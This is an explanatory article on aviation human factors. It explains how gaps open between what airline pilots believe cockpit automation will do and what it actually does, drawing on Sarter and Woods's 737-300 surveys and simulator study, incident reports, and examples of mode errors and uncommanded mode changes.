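# How pilots and automation come to misunderstand each other: the origin of the gap in mode understanding

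## What does a pilot supervise when the automation is flying?

An automation surprise occurs when the automation flying an airliner does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. For example, the aircraft may pass the point where it should have started down, or fly through the altitude where it should have levelled off. This can happen without any equipment failure. Often the automation is following its instructions, but the crew has a different idea of what those instructions are. Researchers in aviation human factors, the study of how people work with aircraft and their equipment, have examined these events since the 1980s. The best-known account comes from Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who worked together at Ohio State University. They trace the surprise to an earlier gap between what the pilot believes the automation is set up to do, is doing and will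 do, and what is actually true. How such a gap can arise depends on how pilots instruct the automation and where the cockpit displays its state.

### The controls and displays

Two devices fly the aircraft. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to set the pitch (nose up or down) and roll (the bank that turns the aircraft). The autothrottle sets the engines' thrust. Both work towards targets, such as an altitude, heading or airspeed. A mode is a configuration of the automation that determines which targets apply and whether pitch or thrust is used to reach them.

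A pilot can give the automation targets in two places. The mode control panel is a row of knobs and buttons within reach of both pilots. The knobs set single values for airspeed, heading, altitude and vertical speed, and the buttons select modes. Each pilot also has a control display unit, a keyboard with a small screen, for typing in a whole route with its altitudes and speeds. The flight management computer works out a path from that route. The computer and these controls make up the flight management system, which can steer the aircraft along the stored path from shortly after takeoff to landing. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe this arrangement on the Boeing 737-300, whose pilots they studied.

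The results of all this appear elsewhere. Short text labels on the main flight display, called mode annunciations, name the modes controlling pitch, roll and thrust, and the modes standing by to take over. A second display shows the route as a map. Targets dialled on the mode control panel stay visible in its windows, while those typed into the control display unit may be on a page that neither pilot has open.

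### One descent

In this example, a 737-300 is cruising at 31,000 feet on a stored route with two modes active, meaning they are controlling the aircraft now. Lateral navigation steers along the route. Vertical navigation holds the stored altitude and speed, and will later fly the stored descent. The flight management computer has used the crew's entries to calculate the top of descent, the point where the aircraft must start down to meet the altitudes required later on the route.

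A controller clears the flight to descend to 24,000 feet when ready, and the pilot turns the altitude knob until the window reads 24,000. The aircraft stays level until the top of descent. Vertical navigation then starts the descent, but it will not take the aircraft below the altitude in the window. Had the pilot left the window at 31,000, the aircraft would have flown level past the top of descent and lost speed, even though a descent was stored in the computer. Some pilots told Sarter and Woods that this had surprised them because they had not realised that the value on the panel overrides the one in the computer.

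Once the window is set, the aircraft begins its descent at the calculated point without further input from the pilots. Then the controller tells them to turn left to a heading of 250 degrees and descend to 10,000 feet. The stored route no longer matches the flight, and the pilot could retype it, but using the panel is quicker. The pilot dials in 250 and presses the heading select button, which immediately ends lateral navigation. The aircraft turns to 250 degrees and holds that heading, away from the route, until somebody changes the heading or the mode.

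The pilot can make the descent to 10,000 feet in level change mode or vertical speed mode. In level change mode, the engines go back to near idle and the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold the airspeed, without targeting a particular rate of descent. In vertical speed mode, the pilot dials a rate, perhaps 1,500 feet a minute, which the autopilot holds while the autothrottle holds the airspeed. Sarter and Woods count at least five methods of changing altitude.

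Heading select, level change and vertical speed are short-term modes that act on the one or two values the pilot has just set. Lateral and vertical navigation follow a long sequence of targets without further input, which suits a flight that is going to plan. SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation*, an entry in an online aviation safety library last revised in November 2025, similarly advises pilots to use the flight management system for cruise and the basic modes when a controller changes the plan at short notice, so that they have time to reprogram the system.

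Near 10,000 feet, the automation ends the descent mode without a further command from the pilot. It captures the altitude, levels the aircraft off, and switches to altitude hold. If the controller then clears the flight to 6,000 feet and the pilot dials 6,000, the aircraft stays at 10,000 because altitude hold does not use the new number. To descend, the pilot has to engage level change or another descent mode. The same knob set a floor in vertical navigation and a destination in level change, but it has no effect in altitude hold.

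Entering a target and engaging a mode that uses it are separate acts. In a simulator study with twenty airline pilots, Sarter and Woods several times saw a pilot enter new targets without engaging a mode to pursue them, then be surprised when the aircraft did not respond. They suggest that these pilots were addressing the automation as they would a colleague. A first officer who hears "six thousand" understands that the captain wants to go there and has a fair idea of how, but the automation needs the pilot to both enter the target and engage a mode.

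The final approach is more complicated because the pilot selects the mode before it can take effect. An instrument landing system at the runway transmits two radio beams: the localizer, which marks the extended centreline, and the glideslope, which marks the angle of descent. If the pilot presses the approach button while the aircraft is outside the beams, the approach mode is armed, but heading select and altitude hold remain active. The approach mode takes over the steering when the aircraft meets the localizer, and the descent when it meets the glideslope.

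An armed mode can also drop out before it engages. The psychologist Earl Wiener's *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* (1993) reprints a case from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA's collection of incident reports by pilots and others. An aircraft was approaching Atlanta at 5,000 feet. It had captured the localizer, and the descent was still armed. The captain turned the heading knob to prepare for a possible missed approach. Pushing the same knob in engages heading hold on that aircraft, and the captain pushed it slightly without realizing. The annunciation changed from "LOC TRK" to "HDG HLD", but the pilot who later wrote the report did not notice. The aircraft drifted right, towards the approach path of the parallel runway, and stayed level as it passed through the glideslope. The reporting pilot only then read the annunciations, disconnected the autopilot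 and steered back, just as the controller called to say they were off course.

### Supervisory control

In such a descent, the pilot chooses modes, supplies targets and watches, and doesn't move a control surface by hand unless something goes wrong. Human factors researchers call this supervisory control, which means instructing and monitoring a machine that controls the process directly.

Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, places the supervisor between two easier positions. Someone driving a manual car through city traffic is in the loop and knows what the car is doing because they are controlling it. Someone who sets the timer on a coffee maker and goes to bed is out of the loop and does not need to watch it. A supervisor is "on the loop" and does not do the work, but must step in if it fails. Barshi, a NASA researcher who also holds airline pilot ratings, imagines having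 to supervise the coffee maker through the night. The machine would have to show its current state, and the supervisor would have to learn the order of its states and know when the next change was due and what might prevent it.

Pilots flying by hand keep track of the aircraft's altitude, speed, attitude and position. When the automation is flying, they must also keep track of what it is set to do, and they cannot infer this from how the aircraft is flying. For example, until the top of descent, an aircraft at 31,000 feet flies the same way whether the altitude window is set to 24,000 or 31,000. An aircraft on a steady heading may be about to join its route or to miss it. Barshi cites Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed from its route when a Soviet fighter shot it down in 1983. In Barshi's account, part of the cause was probably that the pilots did not recognise that their Boeing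 747 had stayed in heading mode instead of changing to navigation mode.

Sarter and Woods treat the automation as a second dynamic process, alongside the flight itself. Its annunciations and targets are raw data from which the pilot has to work out what the automation is doing and what it will do. Sarter and Woods call the ability to track and anticipate its behaviour "mode awareness". Anticipation matters because pilots do not watch the annunciations continuously, and do not need to in cruise, when little changes. A pilot who can predict the next mode change will check the right annunciation at the right time. In a busy approach, several changes may come close together while the crew is also talking to controllers and configuring the aircraft for landing.

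Instructing the automation also takes effort. In another report that Wiener reprints, a controller told a crew to cross a point 40 nautical miles west of a radio beacon at 27,000 feet. The two pilots disagreed about how to program the descent. The captain wanted to enter, falsely, that the anti-icing system would be on, because the computer would then start the descent earlier. The first officer preferred to enter a crossing point five miles short of the real one. While they discussed it and typed, the aircraft stayed level. They descended late in vertical speed mode, at 6,000 feet a minute with the speed brakes out, and crossed the point about 250 to 500 feet too high. The first officer's report also mentions a minor clash of personalities, so the automation may not have been the only cause. But managing the automation took up the time, and the crew would have had less to disagree about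 if there had been fewer ways to descend.

### Where the account comes from

Cockpits of this kind, which pilots called glass cockpits, spread through airline fleets from the 1980s, as microprocessors and colour graphics allowed manufacturers to replace dials with screens. *Transition to Glass* (Wiener, Chute and Moses, 1999) traces the unease about them to the late 1970s. Reports from the US Congress in 1977 and 1980 identified automation as a safety problem for the coming decade. People spoke of "the automation problem", although nobody could say with certainty what it was, and NASA's Ames Research Center began studying it in 1979. Some doubts were about workload, since the new equipment was supposed to let two pilots fly large jets without a flight engineer. Others were about whether an average pilot could manage so many modes.

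*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of pilots flying the Boeing 757 at two US airlines. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft in general but had mixed views on how its automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. In a conference abstract, *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener wrote that the equipment was highly reliable and worked as advertised, and that it reduced physical work but required a great deal of planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring. He also suspected that automation removed small errors but made large ones more likely, though he acknowledged that the evidence was mixed. A simulator comparison of crews in the older DC-9 and its computerised relative, the MD-88, found no statistically significant difference in the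 severity of their errors.

Later authors quote Wiener most often for a set of questions. As Sarter and Woods cite him, the three that pilots most commonly asked in glass cockpits were "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" Sarter and Woods added a fourth, about how in the world the crew got into that mode. All four are about the automation, and a pilot could ask any of them while knowing the aircraft's altitude, speed and position exactly.

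Wiener's survey found that many pilots were still being surprised by the 757's automation, even after more than a year on the aircraft, but it could not show what the surprises were. To find out, Sarter and Woods, with funding from NASA, asked 737-300 pilots to describe incidents in detail and watched crews learning to fly the aircraft. They then built the simulator study around the difficulties they had found.

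In the final report on that work, *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) write that automation surprises begin with "miscommunication and misassessments between the automation and users". These open a gap in the user's understanding of what the automation is set up to do, what it is doing, and what it is going to do. They mention only the user's side of the gap; the other side is the automation's actual state and the behaviour that will follow from it.

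A pilot can be right about one of these three parts and wrong about another. A crew at 31,000 feet with 31,000 still in the altitude window is right about what the automation is doing and wrong about how it is set up. The pilots over Atlanta were wrong about what the automation was doing, because they thought the aircraft was tracking the localizer when it was holding a heading. A pilot who dials in 6,000 feet while in altitude hold and waits for the descent may know the active mode and be wrong only about what it will do with the new altitude.

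Miscommunication and misassessment are also easy to tell apart in a simple case. Wiener and colleagues reprint the report of a pilot in training whose flight was cleared down to 24,000 feet. The pilot inadvertently set 10,000, and both pilots then turned to the keyboard to program the rest of the descent. They were passing 22,000 feet when the controller asked for their altitude. The pilot had miscommunicated by giving the automation a clear but unintended instruction. The misassessment was both pilots' belief that the aircraft would level off at 24,000, which neither checked against the altitude window. Woods and Sarter list events that can start such a mismatch, including mode errors, in which a pilot's action would have been right in a different mode, and indirect mode changes, which the automation makes without an immediately preceding command.

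## How does a gap open between what the pilot believes and what the automation does?

The mismatch starts with a mode error or an indirect mode change, but the crew usually discovers it later. In the sequence Woods and Sarter describe, the crew does not notice from the displays that its picture of the automation is now wrong. The aircraft may keep flying as the crew expects because the wrong setting has not yet affected anything. When the setting takes effect, the aircraft departs from what the crew expected and somebody notices, which is the automation surprise. The crew must then work out what happened and correct it in the time and height that remain. That is usually enough, but some accidents have happened because the misunderstanding lasted too long.

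### A descent that did not start

When Sarter and Woods asked 737-300 pilots about surprises, nine of the reports described vertical navigation failing to start a descent at the top of descent. In one of these incidents, the crew planned to cruise at 31,000 feet and entered that altitude through the control display unit. Air traffic control then told them to level off at 29,000 feet. They did, but left 31,000 in the computer as the cruise altitude.

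The crew saw nothing wrong until the aircraft reached the top of descent shown on the display. They had engaged the autopilot, the autothrottle and vertical navigation, and they expected the descent to begin, but the aircraft stayed level. By the time they had traced the problem to the cruise altitude, the aircraft was past the top of descent and its airspeed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. When they then started the descent, the aircraft was above its stored path, and the computer used a descent rate of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to it. This caused an air traffic control alert, and the airspeed rose to its maximum.

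| Stage | What the crew believed | What the automation was set up to do or was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Level-off at 29,000 feet | The flight now has a lower cruise altitude | Holding 29,000 feet, with 31,000 still stored as the cruise altitude |
| Cruise | The stored descent will start at the displayed point | Holding 29,000 feet, with settings that will prevent the descent from starting |
| Top of descent | The aircraft should be going down now | Still holding 29,000 feet |
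| Past the top of descent | Something is wrong, but the cause is unclear | Still level, while the airspeed falls from 280 to 190 knots |
| Late descent | The aircraft will return to its planned path | Descending at 6,000 feet a minute to regain the path, while the airspeed rises to its limit |

The published account of this incident is short, so the beliefs in the table are partly inferred from what the crew did. Sarter and Woods give the cause but don't explain the computer's rule. Presumably the computer still treated the flight as climbing to 31,000 feet and would start the stored descent only from cruise. The pilots took the cruise altitude to be the altitude at which they were cruising, while the computer used the last value someone had typed in.

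The gap opened when the crew levelled off without changing that number, and it lasted for the whole cruise. If a controller had asked for an early descent and the pilot had used level change mode, the old number might never have mattered, and the crew might never have learned of it. Pilots' reports of surprises therefore leave out an unknown number of gaps that closed by luck before the crew noticed them.

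The surprise at the top of descent showed the crew that the automation was not doing what they expected, but not why. An altitude window left at the cruise altitude would have had the same effect, so the crew could not tell from the aircraft's behaviour which of the two settings was wrong. The aircraft got further above its planned path while they looked for the cause.

The trigger in this case was a change of plan that the pilots carried out but did not enter in the computer. Woods and Sarter give two other triggers as examples, a mode error and an indirect mode change.

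### Mode errors

A mode error is an action that would be right in another mode. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) gives an example from the Airbus A320. Pilots can specify a descent as an angle or as a rate, and they enter both through the same display, where the two look almost the same. A pilot who wants to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees enters the digits 33. If the automation is in the rate mode, the same digits mean 3,300 feet a minute. At an approach speed of 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 800 feet a minute, so the aircraft would go down about four times as fast as the pilot intended.

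The error happens only when the pilot has lost track of the mode and the machine gives the same input different meanings in different modes. If the aircraft had one knob for angles and another for rates, a pilot who had lost track of the mode could still enter 3.3 degrees correctly. A pilot who knew the rate mode was active would change the mode before entering the angle.

Early in British Airways' use of the A320, pilots thought they were flying a flight path angle when the aircraft was in the rate of descent mode, according to remarks by the airline's head of safety that Woods and colleagues quote. The crew abandoned the approach because a ground proximity warning sounded. The warning came from a separate system that measured the aircraft's closeness to the ground, whatever mode the pilots believed they were in. Another operator had two similar incidents on record. The same confusion appears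 to have contributed to the crash of an A320 near Strasbourg in 1992.

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman classified mode errors as slips, in which someone has the right intention but carries out the wrong action. Woods and colleagues find this classification problematic. A pilot who enters 33 has pressed the keys they meant to press. The error is in the pilot's assessment of the situation, because the meaning of the entry depends on a mode that the pilot has misjudged. This also makes the error harder to catch than a typing mistake. A pilot who enters 38 by accident can see the wrong number on the display, but after a mode error the display shows the number the pilot wanted.

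Pilots can lose track of the mode because modes tend to change at a different rhythm from their other actions, so they do not get into the habit of checking the mode with each entry. In an airliner, the second pilot can also change the mode without the first pilot's agreement. Woods and colleagues think this is most troublesome when two experienced pilots have developed different ways of using the automation. The result of one pilot's input can depend on what the other did before it.

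### Targets without a mode

When a pilot enters a target without engaging a mode for it, as some did in the simulator study, the displays give little sign of the missing step. If the pilot dials 6,000 feet, the altitude window shows 6,000, which looks like confirmation that the automation has accepted the instruction. The mode annunciation still shows altitude hold, as it did before the pilot turned the knob, so to discover the problem from the displays, the pilot has to notice that the annunciation has not changed.

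How long the gap lasts depends on what the pilot does next. A pilot who watches the altimeter after dialling the new altitude will soon see that it is not moving, but one who turns to a checklist or a radio call may find out much later. In the meantime, an aircraft at 250 knots covers about four nautical miles every minute.

Researchers first developed the idea of mode error for simple computerised devices such as word processors, where omissions of this kind mattered less. These devices reacted only to the user's commands, so a mode error had to be something the user did. An aircraft on autopilot keeps flying in its last mode whether or not the pilot acts, so a pilot can get into trouble as easily by failing to intervene as by pressing the wrong button.

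### Mode changes that nobody commanded

Early automated systems generally changed modes only when the operator told them to, so an operator who remembered the last command knew the current mode. On later aircraft, the last command no longer reliably indicates the current mode, because the automation can also change modes when the aircraft reaches a target or approaches a safety limit, or when the pilot makes an input for another purpose.

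The most familiar example is the automatic change to altitude hold at the end of a climb or descent. It happens on almost every flight, yet Sarter and Woods found that crews learning to fly the 737-300 had trouble keeping track of it. A pilot who misses the change may then enter a new altitude without engaging a mode to climb or descend to it.

Mode changes that protect the aircraft are less frequent and harder to anticipate. In 28 reports to Sarter and Woods, pilots described being surprised by mode changes they had not commanded. The reports most often concerned the 737-300's automatic change from vertical speed mode to level change mode.

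Suppose a pilot has to be at 10,000 feet by a certain point on the route, works out that this requires a descent of 4,000 feet a minute, and selects that rate in vertical speed mode. The autopilot lowers the nose to achieve the rate, and the autothrottle reduces thrust to keep the speed down. Once the engines are at idle, the autothrottle can't reduce thrust any further, so if the descent is still too steep, the aircraft accelerates. When the airspeed moves too far from the target range, the automation leaves vertical speed mode and engages level change. The autopilot then raises the nose to reduce the airspeed, and the rate of descent drops.

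The same thing can happen in a climb. If the pilot selects a climb rate that the engines cannot sustain, the aircraft loses speed while the automation holds that rate. The automation then switches to level change mode and lowers the nose to recover the speed, so the aircraft climbs more slowly.

Both changes protect the aircraft from a dangerous airspeed, and a pilot who noticed them would probably agree with them. The pilot in the example has not noticed, and still believes that the aircraft is descending at 4,000 feet a minute and will reach 10,000 feet in time. The aircraft is now descending at whatever rate suits its airspeed, and will probably arrive too high. Reviewing their own actions would not show the pilot the mistake, because their instruction was correct for the mode active at the time, they have done nothing since, and the change was triggered by the aircraft's speed.

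The third source of indirect changes is an input that has an additional effect in certain conditions. The A320's open descent mode, like level change, idles the engines and controls airspeed by adjusting the nose's pitch. Woods and colleagues count at least five ways the aircraft can enter this mode. The pilot selects it explicitly in two of them, but in the other three it engages as a result of something else, such as a protection against excessive speed or the selection of a new altitude.

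When the A320 comes within 200 feet of its selected altitude, the automation changes to an altitude acquisition mode to level the aircraft off. If the pilot then selects a lower altitude, open descent engages, even if the pilot only wanted to prepare the next target. In open descent, the engines no longer provide the thrust needed to keep the aircraft on a shallow approach path at its selected speed, and the automation does not apply any altitude limits that the crew stored for the descent. Entering open descent this way contributed to the crash of an A320 at Bangalore in 1990.

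A pilot who turns the altitude knob 300 feet above the old target and one who turns it 100 feet above make the same movement but get different results. The second pilot arguably also made a mode error, since the action would have been harmless before the altitude acquisition mode engaged. The two kinds of trigger can therefore occur together, when a pilot misses an automatic mode change that gives their next input an unexpected effect.

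Because of cases like these, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (Sarter and Woods, 1995) expands the older idea of mode error. Users can keep track of a device that changes modes only on command by remembering the commands they gave. When an aircraft changes modes by itself, the pilot also has to know the conditions for each change and notice when the aircraft is about to meet them.

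### In what sense this is miscommunication

Pilots communicate with the automation by entering numbers and pressing buttons. These inputs convey what the pilot wants it to do, but not why. A pilot who enters 33 on an approach has a path to the runway in mind, but the automation has only the two digits and the active mode. It can take 33 to mean a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, which is a legitimate instruction in other parts of a flight.

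It is hard to make a machine check for this. Woods and colleagues discuss forcing functions, which block an unsuitable action or question the user before carrying it out. They point out that these work only if there is one acceptable way to carry out each intention, or if the machine can infer what the user intends. Inferring intent also requires information about the wider situation, since the same action may be right in one case and wrong in another. Without that information, the machine would have to query almost everything the pilot did.

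A mode annunciation gives only the name of a mode, so the pilot has to remember what the mode does. When "vertical speed" changes to "level change", the new label is accurate, but the pilot also needs to know that pitch now controls airspeed, that the selected rate of descent no longer applies, and that the aircraft may miss the required altitude at the next waypoint. Working this out from the label takes time on a busy approach.

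Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, compares handing control to an autopilot with handing it to another pilot. He imagines a fault that gradually pulls the aircraft to one side. An autopilot would keep turning the control wheel a little further to compensate, and the crew would notice only by chance. A first officer flying by hand would probably remark that they seemed to be correcting more and more, and wonder aloud why. Even if the first officer didn't know the cause, the remark would prompt the captain to look for it.

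Norman supports this with a fuel leak that a captain reported to NASA in 1987. Shortly after the aircraft levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer said that he was feeding all three engines from the number 2 tank, yet the number 3 tank was losing fuel. The captain sent him into the cabin to look at the wing, and while he was away noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. The captain told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft then tended to roll, because the autopilot had been holding the wings level against an imbalance of about 2,000 pounds of fuel. The second officer returned and reported that fuel was pouring from the wing.

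The pilots in this incident knew that the autopilot was keeping the aircraft level, but not how much correction this required. The automation had not changed modes, and they had not given it a wrong instruction. The position of the control wheel was in plain view throughout, but, as Norman points out, nobody had commented on it. The difference between displaying a fact and making its meaning easy to extract, which Woods and Sarter discuss as observability, is therefore important to how long a gap lasts.

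Human partners do not always give better feedback than automation. Norman describes a commuter aircraft that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 while its captain was incapacitated, and possibly already dead. The first officer had told him that the approach was too low and received no answer, but this captain hardly ever answered, so his silence did not seem unusual. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to become incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground, and the other crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem. Norman uses these cases to argue that a lack of feedback can cause trouble even without automation. They also limit his comparison, because a first officer helps the captain notice a fault only if the two habitually talk about what they see.

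### When surprises are most likely

Woods and Sarter conclude that automation surprises are most likely when three conditions occur together: the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the pilot's mental model (their working idea of how the system behaves and why) has gaps, and the automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next in the current situation.

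The change from vertical speed to level change can meet all three conditions. It happens without a command from the pilot. A pilot who does not know the rule, or has forgotten it, has no reason to expect the change. The display marks it with a new label that does not show the lower rate of descent. Removing any one of these conditions would give the pilot a better chance of keeping up. If the automation needed the pilot's approval to change modes, the pilot would know about the change at once. A pilot who understood the rule could watch for the change as the speed approached its limit. A display that showed the new rate and its effect on the descent would help even a pilot who had not expected the change.

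The missed descent fits less well, because the automation surprised the crew by doing nothing. But the crew had relied on it to start the descent without a further command, so they had no action of their own to prompt them to check at the right moment. They also seem not to have known or remembered that the stored cruise altitude could prevent the descent. The display showed a top of descent but didn't make it clear that the aircraft would fly past it.

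Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) put more weight on the second condition. In *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, they trace mode confusion to inaccurate mental models, which lead operators to take inappropriate actions. This describes the pilot who enters 33 in the wrong mode, but it accounts less completely for the automatic change to level change mode. A pilot may understand that change and still miss it while talking to a controller. Their knowledge of the system is then sound, but their belief about the current mode is out of date, and the aircraft can arrive too high without any inappropriate action.

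Woods and Sarter write that the evidence for the three conditions is strong. Their own studies of pilots and other researchers' work found similar difficulties using different methods, which is a good reason to take all three conditions seriously. However, their conclusion is a synthesis of these studies and does not rest on an experiment that varied the three conditions separately and counted the surprises. Designers therefore cannot use it to determine how much each condition adds, or whether the three together cause more trouble than the sum of their separate effects.

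## What do trained pilots misunderstand about the automation?

Gaps in a pilot's mental model are easier to study than weak feedback or uncommanded mode changes, because a researcher can ask pilots what the automation will do and check their answers. In the earliest surveys, researchers only asked pilots whether they thought they understood the automation.

### What pilots said about themselves

Wiener asked Boeing 757 pilots to rate their agreement with a list of statements on a five-point scale. By Sarter and Woods's reading of his results, about 55% of pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that the flight management system still had modes and features they did not understand.

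Sarter and Woods then put the same two statements to 737-300 pilots at one airline, in a survey published in 1992. They sent it to 887 pilots and got 135 replies (about 15%). Respondents averaged 944 hours on the aircraft. 67% agreed that the automation still surprised them and 22% disagreed, while 45% agreed that there were modes they did not understand, 39% disagreed and 16% were neutral.

Sarter and Woods say that these ratings basically replicate Wiener's. That is fair for the first statement, but 45% is more than twice Wiener's 20%. Experience may explain most of the difference. Among the 737-300 pilots with at least 1,200 hours of line flying on the aircraft, 67% disagreed that there were modes they did not understand, so at most a third agreed. Among those with fewer hours, only 28% disagreed.

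Earlier experience with a glass cockpit also seemed to help. Of the 104 pilots who had none, 72% said the automation still surprised them and 54% said there were modes they did not understand. Among the 19 who had flown another glass cockpit, the figures were 42% and 11% (only two pilots).

Opinions changed little over the following decade. In *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward reused 15 of Wiener's statements in autumn 1998 with pilots of the 757 and the closely related 767 at another US airline. Their answers closely matched those of Wiener's pilots and were slightly more favourable to automation, although they had a median of 2,570 hours on type, against 1,100 in the second phase of Wiener's study.

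The pilots who answer surveys like these may not be representative, and they may give the answers they think are expected. Hutchins and colleagues received 575 replies to 2,909 questionnaires, so about four in five pilots did not answer, and most of the 737-300 pilots did not answer their survey either. Pilots who had been surprised by the automation, or those who liked it, may have been more likely to reply. When Hutchins and colleagues asked whether pilots always consulted the mode annunciations, several admitted that they did not, but wrote in the margin that they knew they should.

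### What the surprises were about

Sarter and Woods sorted the 737-300 pilots' descriptions of surprises and unclear modes by subject and left out problems that only one pilot mentioned.

| Subject of the problem | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vertical navigation: how it calculates and flies the path | 38 |
| Vertical navigation: switching to and from the panel's descent modes | 11 |
| Vertical navigation: the "speed descent" version of the mode | 8 |
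| Leaving the approach mode | 6 |
| Entering data in the computer | 54 |
| Mode changes the pilot had not commanded | 28 |
| Rarely used modes and features | 14 |
| Odd or abrupt commands from the flight director, which shows the pilot what pitch and bank to fly | 11 |
| Knowing which targets were active | 10 |
| Choosing among several methods for one task | 10 |
| Entries that did not carry over to related pages | 9 |
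| Effects of partial system failures | 3 |

Vertical navigation caused the most trouble. In 25 of the 38 reports in the first row, pilots said they could not follow how the computer worked out its path, and so could not picture the descent it was about to fly. That row also includes the nine missed descents.

The 54 reports about data entry are less informative about pilots' understanding, because even a pilot who understood the automation's modes very well could have had these problems. The airline was running three slightly different versions of the software at the time, and an entry that worked in one version could fail in another. The computer then displayed "Invalid Entry", which did not help the pilot find the right format. Some of these failures contributed to altitude violations.

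The entries that did not carry over are a clearer example of a faulty mental model. During cruise, a pilot might enter a lower speed on the computer's cruise page and assume the aircraft would keep that speed or slow further in the descent. But the descent page still had the original, higher speed, so the aircraft accelerated at the top of descent. The pilot had assumed that one planned speed applied to the whole flight, while the computer stored a separate speed for each phase.

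The counts show what pilots remembered and chose to write down. They are not rates, because Sarter and Woods did not know how often each pilot used each mode. Pilots have more chances to be surprised by a mode they use every day than by one that is harder to understand but that they seldom use.

### A flight with the questions built in

Sarter and Woods tested pilots' understanding directly in their simulator study, published in 1994. Twenty pilots each flew for about 60 minutes from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had line experience on the aircraft and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were about to finish their training on it and had never flown a glass cockpit before.

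An instructor sat in the other seat and played both the second pilot and the controller, while an observer behind them recorded what the pilot did. Some probes were events in the flight, such as a changed clearance or the loss of a radio signal. Others were questions about hypothetical events, which the researchers asked when the pilot was not busy.

Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with the routine tasks of changing the route, flying a holding pattern, setting up an instrument approach or entering altitude restrictions. But more than fourteen showed deficiencies on each of seven other tasks.

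| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 16 of 20 left out disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the mode annunciations during takeoff | 5 named both of the important ones, 12 named one and 3 named none |
| Say when the go-around mode, for abandoning a landing, becomes available | 5 knew the altitude |
| Leave the approach mode after it has captured both beams | 3 knew all three ways and 7 knew none |
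| Explain how vertical navigation controls speed in its two kinds of descent | 9 were right about the "path" descent and 8 about the "speed" descent |
| Say where each of those descents ends | 12 were right about the path descent and 9 about the speed descent |
| Explain what follows from losing the glideslope signal | 54% were right about a loss above 1,500 feet and 15% about one below it |

The last row gives percentages because Sarter and Woods report percentages. These percentages fit a group of thirteen pilots better than one of twenty, so some pilots probably did not answer those questions.

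The aborted takeoff shows what a pilot could misunderstand. On this aircraft, the autothrottle advances the throttles to takeoff thrust at the start of the takeoff roll and keeps driving them towards that setting until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. It then changes to a mode called throttle hold, in which it leaves the throttles where they are and the pilot can move them freely.

Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abort at 40 knots. Sixteen said they would pull the throttles back, select reverse thrust and brake. This would have worked at 80 knots, but at 40 knots the autothrottle would still be in its first mode. Unless the pilot disconnected it first, it would push the throttles forward again while the pilot was trying to stop.

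When the researchers asked these sixteen whether they would also disconnect the autothrottle, three realised they had missed a step. They knew how the autothrottle worked but had not applied that knowledge to an abort. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the throttles back by hand, just in case. One of the four pilots who gave the right answer at once thought disconnecting the autothrottle was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise, so a test of the procedure would not have revealed that gap.

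It is less certain that the sixteen pilots would have mishandled a real abort, because they were only describing what they would do. Some argued in the debriefing that a pilot with a hand on the throttles might feel them move and hold them back. Sarter and Woods doubted this, since a pilot who did not understand the autothrottle would be unlikely to expect the movement. Even so, the answers are better evidence of what the pilots knew than of how quickly they could have recovered.

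Some pilots also misunderstood how to leave the approach mode. Once the mode has captured both beams, a pilot can leave it by pressing the go-around buttons on the throttles, by switching off the autopilot and both flight directors, or by retuning the navigation radio. Six pilots wrongly thought they could press the approach button again. Five would have selected another pitch mode, such as altitude hold, and four another roll mode, such as heading select.

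These were reasonable guesses, since heading select does end lateral navigation. In a real case from the 1992 survey, a controller suddenly told a crew on final approach to hold their altitude and turn left 90 degrees. The crew tried altitude hold and heading select, but neither would engage, and they finally switched off all the automatic flight systems.

The study was small, and its volunteers all flew the same type of aircraft. The observer scored each flight live, without a video recording, so nobody could check the scores afterwards. Sarter and Woods also chose situations in which they expected trouble. The results therefore cannot show how much of the automation an average pilot misunderstands, but they do show that pilots who handled ordinary flights competently could have serious gaps in their understanding of how it behaves in other situations.

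### What experience improved

Pilots with line experience did clearly better than new pilots on three tasks. One was using lateral navigation to fly outward from a radio beacon along a bearing. Lateral navigation always steers the aircraft towards a waypoint, so the pilot first has to create an artificial one on that bearing. All six new pilots had difficulty with this, compared with half of the experienced ones.

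The researchers also asked the pilots what would happen if they selected too high a rate of climb in vertical speed mode. None of the six new pilots knew that the automation would switch to level change, but nine of the fourteen experienced pilots did. Five of the new pilots failed to program an unplanned descent during cruise, while all of the experienced pilots succeeded.

Experienced pilots were also less likely to enter a target and forget to engage a mode for it. Five new pilots made this mistake a total of nine times, while two experienced pilots made it once each. But five experienced pilots, along with three new ones, engaged the approach mode without first lowering the altitude in the panel's window, and were surprised when the aircraft did not start down.

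Sarter and Woods conclude that new pilots tended to use the highest level of automation whatever the situation. Their figures support this on only one of the three tasks where they compared pilots' choices. Most new pilots used lateral navigation to fly outward from the beacon at low altitude, when a simpler mode on the panel would have been quicker. But all six chose the simpler level change mode for an early climb. Five of them chose it again for an unexpected descent at 29,000 feet, where most of the experienced pilots reprogrammed vertical navigation because they had time. The new pilots seem to have been poor at matching the mode to the time available.

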